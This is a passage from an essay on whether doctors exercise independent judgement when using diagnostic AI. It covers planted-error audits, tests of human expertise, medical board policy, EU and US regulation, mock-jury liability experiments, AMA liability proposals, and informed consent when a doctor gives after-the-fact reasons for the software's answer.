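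Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, propose a different kind of forcing, in which the software presents arguments for two competing diagnoses and the clinician has to choose between them. In the pneumonia case, one argument might be based on the fever and the other on the ankles. They describe a trial design but no results. All participants see the ordinary software before the new version, so any improvement could come from practice.

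One question in their questionnaire is whether clinicians would have made essentially the same decisions without the system. It concerns independence in the counterfactual sense, but the answers will mainly show how independent the clinicians felt. The estate agents in the pricing experiment would presumably have answered yes to a similar question.

*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies have found that cognitive forcing makes automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue, where physicians see so many prompts that they stop attending to them. Clinicians could likewise stop attending to a compulsory box labelled "reasons for agreeing with the AI". They could also easily fill it in with a chatbot, which would give the board a longer explanation with a likelihood ratio no higher than before.

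### Planting errors

To pass a planted-error test, a doctor has to find the error, not just explain well. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI's judgement in science, includes steps that a hospital could adapt. Reviewers would work out the right answer to a practice case without AI, as a reference. They would then change one thing in the software's output, such as replacing "heart failure" with "pneumonia", and ask doctors where the output went wrong and which evidence shows it.

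The protocol also compares people who know they are looking for errors with people who don't. This would be especially useful in a hospital, because a doctor who catches errors only after a warning is able to find them but may not routinely check for them. The protocol's example comes from organic chemistry, and it calls for tests with clinical cases before anyone uses it in patient care.

The audit should include both false alarms and missed diseases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images less. But according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the same radiologists handled the AI's false alarms well, so an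 audit that planted only false alarms would have made them look much more careful than they were.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as catching an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct output (17%). Some may have had no reason to revise a rating that was already right. An auditor who looked only for changed answers would have missed most of the checking.

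Failing to spot an error is often weak evidence that a doctor copied. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Suppose an error is so subtle that only 30% of careful doctors reject it, along with 5% of followers. Careful doctors are then six times as likely as followers to reject it, so a rejection is good evidence of careful judgement. But 70% of careful doctors and 95% of followers accept it, a ratio of about 0.74, so an acceptance lowers the probability that a doctor was careful only from 50% to 42%. A board that disciplined doctors for missing a single error would punish many careful ones.

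Doctors can prepare for audits too. They may recognise the practice cases, hear about them from colleagues, or start rejecting anything that looks odd. Auditors can detect this last habit by mixing in correct answers and counting how often a doctor rejects them. Varying the cases makes them harder to recognise or pass on, although a doctor may still be more careful with any case that looks like a test.

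### Disagreements with real patients

A hospital can also use the record of a doctor's disagreements with the software in ordinary work. The record is evidence of independent judgement if the doctor disagrees more often when the software turns out to be wrong, and if the reasons recorded at the time concern something the software had missed. The number of disagreements proves little by Goldman's test, and a doctor who knows that someone is counting could also disagree in minor ways, such as by changing a dose slightly.

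Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for a similar question, which is whether doctors' decisions contain useful information that an algorithm's inputs don't. The test starts from the assumption that they don't:

outcome ⫫ doctor's decision | algorithm's inputs

If doctors add nothing to the algorithm's inputs, their decisions don't improve predictions of what will happen to the patient once those inputs are known. To test this, the researchers pair patients with the same inputs, swap the doctors' decisions within each pair, and check whether the decisions become less accurate. If the doctors add nothing, swapping should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it.

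They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine, swapping the two admission decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. The doctors evidently knew something that the score leaves out. They may, for instance, have asked whether the patient took blood thinners.

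Yet the doctors were less accurate overall than a simple rule based on the score. Their decisions to admit or discharge were right for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right for 66%, with nearly as few missed emergencies. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether doctors contribute anything. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that admission can itself affect what happens to a patient, which limits the result. The result also required data on thousands of patients and describes the doctors only as a group.

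### If the patient does well, does it matter?

A hospital manager might object that only outcomes matter, so if the patients who get antibiotics have pneumonia and recover, it makes no difference whether the doctor or the software made the diagnosis.

This is a good objection when the doctor's assessment wouldn't make the diagnosis more accurate. That depends largely on whether the doctor and the software make the same mistakes. Suppose the only possible answers are pneumonia and no pneumonia, and the software is right for 90% of patients while doctors working alone are right for 80%.

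| | Unrelated mistakes | Doctor is wrong whenever the software is | Doctor copies the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| Only the software right | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Only the doctor right | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Right if a further test settles every disagreement | 98% | 90% | 90% |

If the doctor's and the software's mistakes are unrelated, an independent assessment can raise accuracy from 90% to 98%, and when the two agree, they are right about 97% of the time. If the doctor also makes all of the software's mistakes, assessing the case is no more accurate than copying the software's answer.

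But the gain in the first column depends on somebody ordering a further test, such as a scan, and on that test giving the right answer. Accuracy stays at 90% if the doctor always defers to the software, and falls to 80% if the doctor always overrules it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) shows that radiologists can also fail to gain from an AI's predictions. Information about the patient that the AI lacked made them more accurate, but the predictions didn't help on average, because the radiologists combined them badly with what they already knew.

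Everett's written cases are close to a situation where independent judgement adds little, because the AI had the same text as the doctors, who couldn't examine anyone. Neither group of doctors did better than the AI alone. The emergency patients with bleeding were different because doctors could learn things from them that weren't in the score. Breast screening may also benefit from separate opinions. Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a study in which mammograms flagged by both the AI and one radiologist were the most likely to show cancer, at 25%.

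The value of a doctor's assessment can also vary from patient to patient. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the sepsis software on the records of 6,928 patients. Following its recommendations looked better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but the advantage disappeared for patients with several badly abnormal organ systems and for those with widely differing treatment options. A hospital that looked only at average outcomes could reasonably conclude that doctors should defer to the software, and would then lose their judgement where it was most useful.

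Independent assessment takes time, and Ashoo asks why anyone would use AI if the physician has to reconstruct its whole argument to check it. Perhaps the physician shouldn't do so in routine cases when the program is well tested. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own opinion before seeing the program's only in complicated cases and in a random sample of the rest. The sample would also help the hospital notice if the software got worse, for example after an update, because doctors who answer first would begin to disagree with it more often, whereas doctors who copy its answers would not.

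## What regulators, medical boards and juries ask of the explanation

A hospital can record a doctor's first opinion or plant errors in practice cases, but medical boards, regulators and juries usually have no such records. Medical boards want to know whether the doctor can give reasons, regulators whether the software allowed the doctor to check it, and juries whether the doctor was careless.

### The medical boards' rationale

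The main US guidance for doctors is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards. The federation can't discipline anyone itself, but delegates from the country's 70 medical boards voted for the policy, according to Law360.

Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale. Following the recommendation without one may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. The reason should generally be that following the recommendation would not have met the standard of care.

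The remark about good outcomes is sensible for boards, which have to think about the doctor's next patient. But the doctor who accepted the 80% and then searched the chart can supply a good rationale. The policy asks doctors to be prepared to give a rationale but doesn't require that they had it when they made the decision, so it will mainly catch doctors who have no reasons to offer.

Under a stricter sentence in the policy, a doctor who applies no human judgement to an AI's output violates professional duties. The doctor who searched the chart for support probably broke that rule, but the explanation that satisfies the rationale requirement also hides the violation.

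The doctor who relied on the program's validation has the opposite problem. "The program is more accurate than I am for patients like this one" is an honest rationale, but a board could take it as an admission that the doctor applied no judgement. The FSMB expects doctors to know enough about a tool's design and training data to assess its reliability, which suggests that boards may give some credit for assessing the tool, but it doesn't settle whether that is enough. A doctor who fears that the honest rationale will be taken as an admission has a reason to cite the fever instead.

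The policy doesn't rule out black-box tools, but a doctor who uses one should still offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it arrived at its output and explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. Doctors can often justify their decision honestly, but they may have to guess how the tool reached its output. A doctor might reasonably suppose that the 80% came from the shadow when the program had responded to some irrelevant mark on the film. The board would then have a plausible but false account of the software, and perhaps of the doctor too.

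Two other parts of the policy could give boards better evidence. The FSMB wants the record to show how the doctor used the AI's result, and it wants developers to design tools that boards can audit when a doctor has relied on one. A board would learn far more from a note such as "My estimate 30%, software 80%, film reread for heart failure" than from a list of findings. Boards already act on bad records, which were the basis for 6% of disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. They would find it much harder to act on a note that is accurate and complete except for the order of events.

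The guidance may change. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (May 2026) describes a group set up to reassess the 2024 policy and draft recommendations or model guidelines. The group will consider documentation and the standard of care, but it will focus on AI that works with little or no physician supervision, where there may be no doctor's decision to explain.

### Software that a doctor could check

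US device law regulates the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support programs from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's January 2026 guidance sets out how the agency applies the criteria for this exemption. An exempt program must be open to a doctor's review and must not analyse medical images, so a program that analyses the chest X-ray in the pneumonia case is a device however clear its explanations are.

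A program can meet the condition that doctors be able to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations even if no doctor ever does, so a doctor can't show that they reviewed a recommendation just because the software allowed it. The condition might still matter to a board, because a doctor can't easily argue that checking was impossible if the basis was on the screen. That argument is much stronger if the software didn't show the basis.

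Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also covers design, requiring developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override an output, and the system must help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval.

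A hospital could meet these duties with a training course and an override button, and its doctors could still accept every score. Training doesn't guarantee that doctors will check what an algorithm recommends. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

Article 86 is more relevant to the pneumonia doctor's explanation. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, and the explanation has to cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An answer that mentions only the fever, the white cell count and the shadow couldn't meet this requirement, because it leaves out the AI's role.

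But the right covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the list. Being a medical device is not enough to put diagnostic software on it. A patient might therefore be entitled to learn how AI affected her place in the queue but not, under this article, how it affected her diagnosis. The duty to explain falls on the hospital, which would have to find out what role the AI played. If it just asks the doctor, it will get the doctor's recollection, which can be unreliable. The Act does require organisations to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, and those could show when the score appeared.

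As passed in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest.

### Doctors who review insurance claims

The US laws that come closest to requiring independent judgement concern doctors who work for insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, exercise independent medical judgement and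 not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. According to JUCM, the American Medical Association has similarly recommended that "physicians with appropriate expertise" review coverage decisions.

Unlike the FDA's criterion, these laws govern what a person does. How much they require depends on how courts read them. A medical director who glances at the chart before confirming the software's denial has not relied *solely* on the software. Neither law requires the director to form a view before seeing the software's answer, so a careful critical review could satisfy both.

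A written denial that cites the patient's history doesn't prove that the director read that history, particularly if software drafted the text. The insurer's computer records could be better evidence. If the director opened none of the documents, or closed a forty-page history after ten seconds, the stated reasons didn't come from reading the file. A record that the file was open for an hour would prove less, since the director might not have been reading it.

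### Mock juries and the missed brain bleed

Jurors are ordinary people deciding whether a doctor took proper care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how AI affects that decision. More than 1,300 members of the public read about lawsuits against two radiologists. One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other had missed lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found what the radiologist missed. The figures for the brain bleed were:

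| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the lung cancer. Fewer sided against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

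The harsher verdicts aren't obviously unfair. A flag gives the radiologist a reason to look at one spot again, so missing a bleed after a warning may well be worse than missing it without one. But the jurors knew that this warning was correct. Suppose 1,000 patients have brain scans and 20 have a bleed. An AI correctly flags 18 of those 20 and mistakenly flags 49 of the other 980. A radiologist who dismissed one of its 67 flags at random would be right 73% of the time. A jury never hears about those 49 patients, so unless it is told the error rate, it could easily conclude that the radiologist ignored an AI whose warnings were nearly always right.

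The researchers then tested whether the way a radiologist uses the AI affects whom people side with. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. Of those who read about the single reading, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those who read about the double reading.

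The two versions differed both in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist gave an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the result can't show which difference mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study didn't explore people's reasons. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI, but that description fits poorly with a radiologist who had just rejected the AI's answer. Perhaps jurors simply thought that a radiologist who looks twice is more careful.

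Jurors have some reason to value an opinion that a clinician formed before seeing the AI's answer, since it can't be a copy. But forming an opinion first doesn't ensure that the clinician will then judge the AI's answer well. The veterinary radiologists answered first and still rejected a lot of correct advice. A hospital that adopted double reading to please juries might make its radiologists easier to defend without making them better at finding bleeds.

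Neither experiment varied the radiologist's explanation, so they don't show how far a good one would sway a jury. They also used short written cases, without the expert witnesses and jury deliberation of a real trial. The doctor in the double-reading study rejected an AI that was right, whereas the doctor in the pneumonia case may have followed one that was wrong. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too. The closest evidence on following a wrong AI is in the second row of the table, where the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection but did no harm either.

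### The incentive to agree

Suppose a radiologist looks at a spot that the AI has flagged and puts the chance of a bleed at 10%. If every missed bleed led to a trial, and real juries behaved like the mock ones, the risk of losing in court after letting it go would be

with the flag: 0.10 × 72.9% ≈ 7.3%

without AI: 0.10 × 56% ≈ 5.6%

Most missed diagnoses never reach a court, so the real legal risks are much smaller. But the radiologist can avoid nearly all of this risk by ordering another scan. The flag makes that more tempting, even though it doesn't raise the radiologist's own estimate of how likely a bleed is. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the patient then faces anxiety and further tests.

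Doctors seem well aware of the risk. Readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* said the legal implications made it difficult not to follow up the AI's findings. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep those findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them years later. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes earlier experiments by Tobia and colleagues, in which potential jurors were surprisingly favourable to doctors' use of AI. That is reassuring for doctors who want to use AI, and it gives them another reason to follow its recommendations.

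The medical boards' policy also encourages doctors to agree with the algorithm, though less strongly, because agreeing and explaining later is much less work at the end of a shift. If the doctor in the pneumonia case sticks with 30% and withholds antibiotics, the doctor has to write down why, and defend the decision if the patient gets worse. If the doctor prescribes, the doctor only has to be prepared to give a rationale, and the fever, the white cell count and the shadow are already in the chart.

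There is a case for requiring more explanation from doctors who disagree with a program. If the program is more accurate than they are, a large share of their departures from it will be mistakes, and having to write down a reason may prevent some of them. The intensive-care doctors who stopped dangerous doses could have given their reason in one line. But the requirement may deter doctors with real but modest doubts, who are often the only people in a position to catch a plausible error.

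Their silence would also make everyone else's agreement less informative. In the earlier example, a doctor who accepted 90% of the software's correct pneumonia diagnoses and 45% of its incorrect ones raised the odds of pneumonia from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1 by agreeing. Suppose that fear of a lawsuit makes the doctor give way in half of the cases they would otherwise have rejected. They now accept 95% of the correct diagnoses and 72.5% of the incorrect ones:

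4 × 95 / 72.5 ≈ 5.2

Agreement now raises the probability of pneumonia from 80% to only about 84%, instead of 89%. The doctor's skill hasn't changed, and the explanation in the chart would look the same.

Telling juries the AI's error rate would be an easy way to weaken this incentive. Boards could also ask doctors to record their reasons when they make a decision, whether or not they agree with the software. Agreeing would then at least take as much work as disagreeing, even if many entries became stock sentences.

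### Accountability without control

Physicians' main complaint is that they have to answer for things they can't see or change. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on an AMA brief which argues that doctors shouldn't have to prevent harm from AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which make one party cover the other's losses.

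In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wanted hospitals, insurers and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible if that use leads to harm. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one of the AMA's examples, in which a program makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and the physician can't verify what went into it. Bettelheim also describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If a licence can do that, it protects the developer even when the clinician had no real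 chance of spotting the mistake.

Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that "physicians have to be in the loop". *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which the AMA published three months before the call for a liability shield, lists clinical judgement and accountability among the things patients will still need from doctors because technology alone can't provide them. This position is compatible with the shield if doctors answer for their own judgement and others answer for hidden defects. But then somebody has to establish whether the doctor exercised any judgement,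 and the proposed shield makes that more important.

The reason is the phrase "as intended". If a program is exempt from device law because its developer doesn't intend doctors to rely primarily on it, a doctor who copied its output arguably didn't use it as intended and wouldn't qualify for the shield. To qualify, the doctor would have to show that they had reviewed the recommendation, and would very likely cite the fever, the white cell count and the shadow.

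The best argument for keeping responsibility with physicians is that they can catch errors nobody else can. The developer will never see this patient's ankles, and if the law protected doctors whenever they followed a program, they would have less reason to look at them. The FSMB holds the physician "ultimately responsible". The boards also have a practical reason for this position, because state boards regulate doctors, not tools. If a doctor could answer a complaint by blaming the program, a board would often have nobody to discipline.

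Those arguments justify holding doctors responsible for what they could have found, but not for everything that goes wrong. The AI researcher Martin Hilbert told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

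Who is responsible in the breathless patient's case depends on what went wrong. If the patient has heart failure and the swollen ankles were visible, the doctor should answer for not examining them or not taking them seriously. If the program used last year's X-ray and didn't display the date, the fault lies mainly with the developer, or with the hospital that connected the program to the wrong files. If the hospital required doctors to use the program and allowed them four minutes per patient, the hospital should answer for the checks they had no time to do. The doctor's explanation could be the same in all three cases, but a board or court could tell them apart from the examination notes, the program's inputs and the staffing records.

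## What the explanation means for informed consent

When the breathless patient asks why she needs antibiotics, the doctor's answer helps her decide whether to take them. Informed consent is agreement to treatment from a patient who is able to decide, has enough information and isn't under pressure. According to FSMB, that information includes the diagnosis, the treatment options, their risks and benefits, and any reasonable alternatives. The doctor could tell her all of this and explain the diagnosis using the fever, the white cell count and the shadow, and she could still be wrong about whether the doctor had worked out the diagnosis or accepted the software's.

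### Two tests of what to disclose

Courts mainly judge whether a doctor said enough by what a reasonable doctor would have told the patient or by what a reasonable patient would have wanted to know. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reports that US states are split roughly evenly between these two tests. A well-known statement of the patient-based test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), about a young man whose surgeon hadn't warned him that a back operation could paralyse him. Under that test, a doctor must disclose "material" risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding.

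The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention it, partly because she thought women who knew about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left severely disabled. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. It added that a risk can be material because the particular patient would care about it, even if most patients wouldn't.

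*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) reports that disclosure is also viewed from the patient's side under Chinese law. Article 1219 of the Civil Code requires doctors always to explain the patient's condition and treatment. For surgery and other special treatments or examinations, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and get explicit consent. Some US states similarly limit the legal duty to surgery and other invasive procedures. A doctor may therefore have to disclose much less before prescribing antibiotics than before operating.

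Courts developed these tests mainly for the risks of treatment. It is much less clear whether they cover how the doctor arrived at the advice.

### Does the patient consent under a false belief?

The argument that a rationalised explanation undermines consent goes like this:

1. Patients take a doctor's reasons to be the result of an assessment of their case.
2. For some decisions, it is material to the patient whether anyone made such an assessment.
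3. A rationalised explanation implies that the doctor made one when the doctor didn't.
4. Therefore, some patients consent because of a false belief about the basis of the advice.

The first premise is plausible. In a small UK survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) quote a respondent with a chronic illness who expects a doctor to "know exactly why decisions are being made". The third premise is true of the doctor who accepted the 80% and then searched the chart, but not of the one who went back to the X-ray. Ankolekar (2026) similarly argues in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may be passing on its conclusion when explaining the decision to the patient.

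Whether the second premise holds depends on the decision. A course of antibiotics is short and usually safe, delay can be dangerous, and a patient in an emergency department can't easily go elsewhere. Most people would probably take the antibiotics if the chance of pneumonia was 80%, whoever had worked it out. But this patient might well want to know that the doctor had estimated the chance at 30%. She might then mention that she has been sleeping upright in a chair all week, which suggests heart failure.

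In Cohen's main example, a doctor recommends that a man with prostate cancer have elective surgery to remove his prostate rather than have the tumour monitored. The doctor carefully explains the surgery and its risks, including erectile dysfunction and incontinence, but does not say that the recommendation came from an AI system that had analysed the patient's age, tumour size and other details in his record.

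Suppose the doctor had put the chance that the cancer would become dangerous without surgery at 10%, the software said 30%, and the doctor moved three quarters of the way:

10 + 0.75 × (30 − 10) = 25%

Suppose also that the man would accept the risks of surgery if the chance was above 20%. If the doctor tells him it is 25%, he agrees to the operation. If he hears that the doctor thought 10% and the software said 30%, he may well get a second opinion first, and he probably has weeks to get one. A reasonable patient could want to know about this disagreement before deciding, even though 25% could still be the best estimate and he could still choose surgery.

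The patient might also want to know what the software was designed to achieve. If its developers trained it to recommend whatever gives the longest survival, it may not account for incontinence, which could matter more to him. He is less likely to ask if he thinks the recommendation came from a doctor who had already considered incontinence.

### Consent has never required the doctor's thought process

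Cohen points out that a doctor making a recommendation may draw on vague memories of medical school, what colleagues did during training, recent journal articles and their last 30 patients. The law doesn't require doctors to recite all this, and most patients would find it odd if they did. If software is just one more input, doctors don't have to mention it either. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors don't usually discuss automatic readings of heart tracings or summaries from medical reference sites, though these also affect treatment.

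This is a good defence of saying nothing about how the doctor reached a decision, but it doesn't cover giving a rationalised explanation. A doctor can recommend antibiotics without claiming anything about where the idea came from, but one who says "I worked out that it was pneumonia from the shadow on your X-ray" is making a claim about their own reasoning, which may be false.

Cohen thinks that even under existing law, a patient might have a good claim if they asked whether the doctor had relied on AI and the doctor falsely denied it. The legal scholar Sara Gerke takes a similar view of the law in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). There have been few cases, and doctors mostly have no duty to disclose that they used AI, except perhaps when a patient asks directly, which few patients will know to do.

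Whether the software was just an input also depends on how the doctor used it. Cohen considers a rival comparison, with surgeons who take over an operation without the patient's agreement. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient who said he had asked for a particular surgeon later learned that two colleagues had operated instead, and New Jersey's highest court held that he could sue. Cohen then imagines a patient who goes to a renowned diagnostician but unknowingly gets a junior colleague's diagnosis. He thinks software is more like that junior colleague the more automatically the doctor adopts its recommendations.

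In the pneumonia case, the doctor who rechecked the film used the software as an input, while the doctor who accepted the score and then searched the chart used it more like a substitute. Both gave the same explanation, so the patient could not tell which comparison applied to her. Cohen finds the substitute comparison interesting, but not strong enough to change his overall conclusion that US doctors generally don't break informed consent law by failing to mention AI.

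Cohen also discusses a stricter standard from Howard Brody, who proposed in 1989 that doctors should make their basic thinking transparent to the patient, in effect by thinking out loud. A rationalised explanation would fail this test even if every fact in it was true. Cohen worries that doctors would constantly fail it by not mentioning the colleagues and articles they had relied on. A more modest rule would avoid that problem by letting doctors leave out how they reached a recommendation, while requiring that anything they do say about it be true.

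### The patient may know all the risks

A doctor who copied the software can still describe the risks of antibiotics completely and correctly. In most US consent cases, the patient has to show that an undisclosed risk happened, and that they, or a prudent person in their position, would have refused the treatment if they had known about it. If the breathless patient turns out to have heart failure, the harm comes from a missed diagnosis rather than an undisclosed risk of antibiotics, so her claim would be for malpractice.

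The patient's consent to the antibiotics may have been valid, because she knew what she was taking and what it could do. But her trust in the doctor as someone who had assessed her was misplaced. That matters even if the diagnosis was right, because trust affects whether she follows the doctor's next advice, seeks another opinion, or mentions a symptom the doctor hasn't raised.

But consent and trust aren't completely separate, because the alternatives a patient hears about depend on the diagnosis. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable. A doctor who never considered heart failure won't mention a heart scan or drugs to remove excess fluid. The patient will assume the doctor considered the other possibilities and ruled them out.

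### The software may be the better adviser

If the software is more accurate than the doctor, the patient is better off with advice based on it. Cohen, like supporters of the Validation View, compares such software with drugs, and adds that doctors prescribe approved drugs without having studied the trials. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus. They compare using an unexplainable tool with following clinical practice guidelines, and dispute the claim that a doctor who uses such a tool can't be diligent.

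This is a good reason to follow a well-tested program, and the doctor could give it to the patient. It doesn't justify saying that the advice was based on the fever.

Some patients might reject good advice once they know it came from software. Suppose 100 patients each have an 80% chance of pneumonia, and ten of them refuse antibiotics because software was involved. If the refusals are unrelated to who is ill, about eight of the ten will miss treatment they need, and two will avoid drugs that wouldn't have helped. Cohen takes this harm seriously. But Montgomery's doctor also worried about what patients would choose, and the court didn't accept this as a reason for keeping them uninformed. Her case concerned a serious physical risk, so it doesn't settle what patients should hear about software. Still, a doctor who expects a patient to distrust a reliable program can explain why it is reliable.

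If the law is to change, Cohen would require disclosure mainly when a hospital policy or an insurer's rules make it hard for the doctor to reject the software's recommendation, or when the doctor has no good reason to think the recommendation is right. By that standard, a doctor who accepted the 80% without knowing whether anybody had tested the program has more need to mention it than a doctor practising justified deference, but also more reason to keep quiet about it.

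### More disclosure may not inform

Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens already have difficulty finding, understanding or using the health information they need. Too much technical detail can lead patients to give up and defer to the doctor. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues warn that telling patients about every AI tool could overwhelm them and erode their trust. Zhang expects some doctors to recite technical details and every possible risk to protect themselves.

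These are good objections to long disclosures and to adding a line about machine learning to a form that nobody reads. They don't rule out a sentence or two telling the patient with pneumonia whether the doctor examined the evidence and whether the doctor and the software disagreed. She needs to know both, but not how the software works.

A colleague suggested to Cohen that doctors could first ask patients whether they want to know how the recommendation came about. He doubts this would work, because people can't easily tell whether they want information before they know what it is. A patient who says no may be expecting a lecture about algorithms, but might have wanted to know that the doctor and the software disagreed.

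### What patients want to know

The survey that Kikuchi reported found that many patients want to know when AI is involved. The American College of Physicians cites another survey in which nearly 60% of Americans worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians.

Smith and Ives's respondents gave more detailed answers in mid-2024, but there were only 42, mostly patients and health professionals, and the researchers don't claim they were representative. The respondent with a chronic illness wanted a record of the reasoning behind each decision, and professionals who could answer detailed questions if something went wrong. A clinician said most patients preferred to leave decisions to the clinician's judgement, with clear communication and a chance to ask questions. Patients who leave decisions to their doctors have even more reason to care whether the doctors use their own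 judgement.

People can want to know about AI without choosing differently because of it. Cohen describes testing this by giving people the same medical scenario with and without the information about AI and seeing whether they still accept the recommendation. He guessed that people would care most when the decision was important and the doctor had mainly or automatically followed the software, but none of these surveys tested that.

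An experiment could also separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the doctor not assessing the evidence. One group would read that the doctor had examined the evidence and then used software, and another that the doctor had accepted the software's answer without examining the evidence. Everything else, including the risks and the chance of benefit, would stay the same. If only the second group asked for another opinion, that would suggest people care less about AI than about whether anyone examined the evidence. The answers might change over time. Cohen notes that patients' reactions depend partly on how common they think medical AI is, which depends on whether doctors tell them about it.

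### What the guidance asks doctors to say

The medical boards' policy is stricter than the law as Cohen reads it. Besides the rationale requirement, it says doctors must be able to "independently explain" components of the diagnosis and treatment options, and that an AI-generated list of risks and benefits isn't informed consent. Doctors should also tell patients when and how they use AI, and get consent before using an AI tool, because the tool may process the patient's data.

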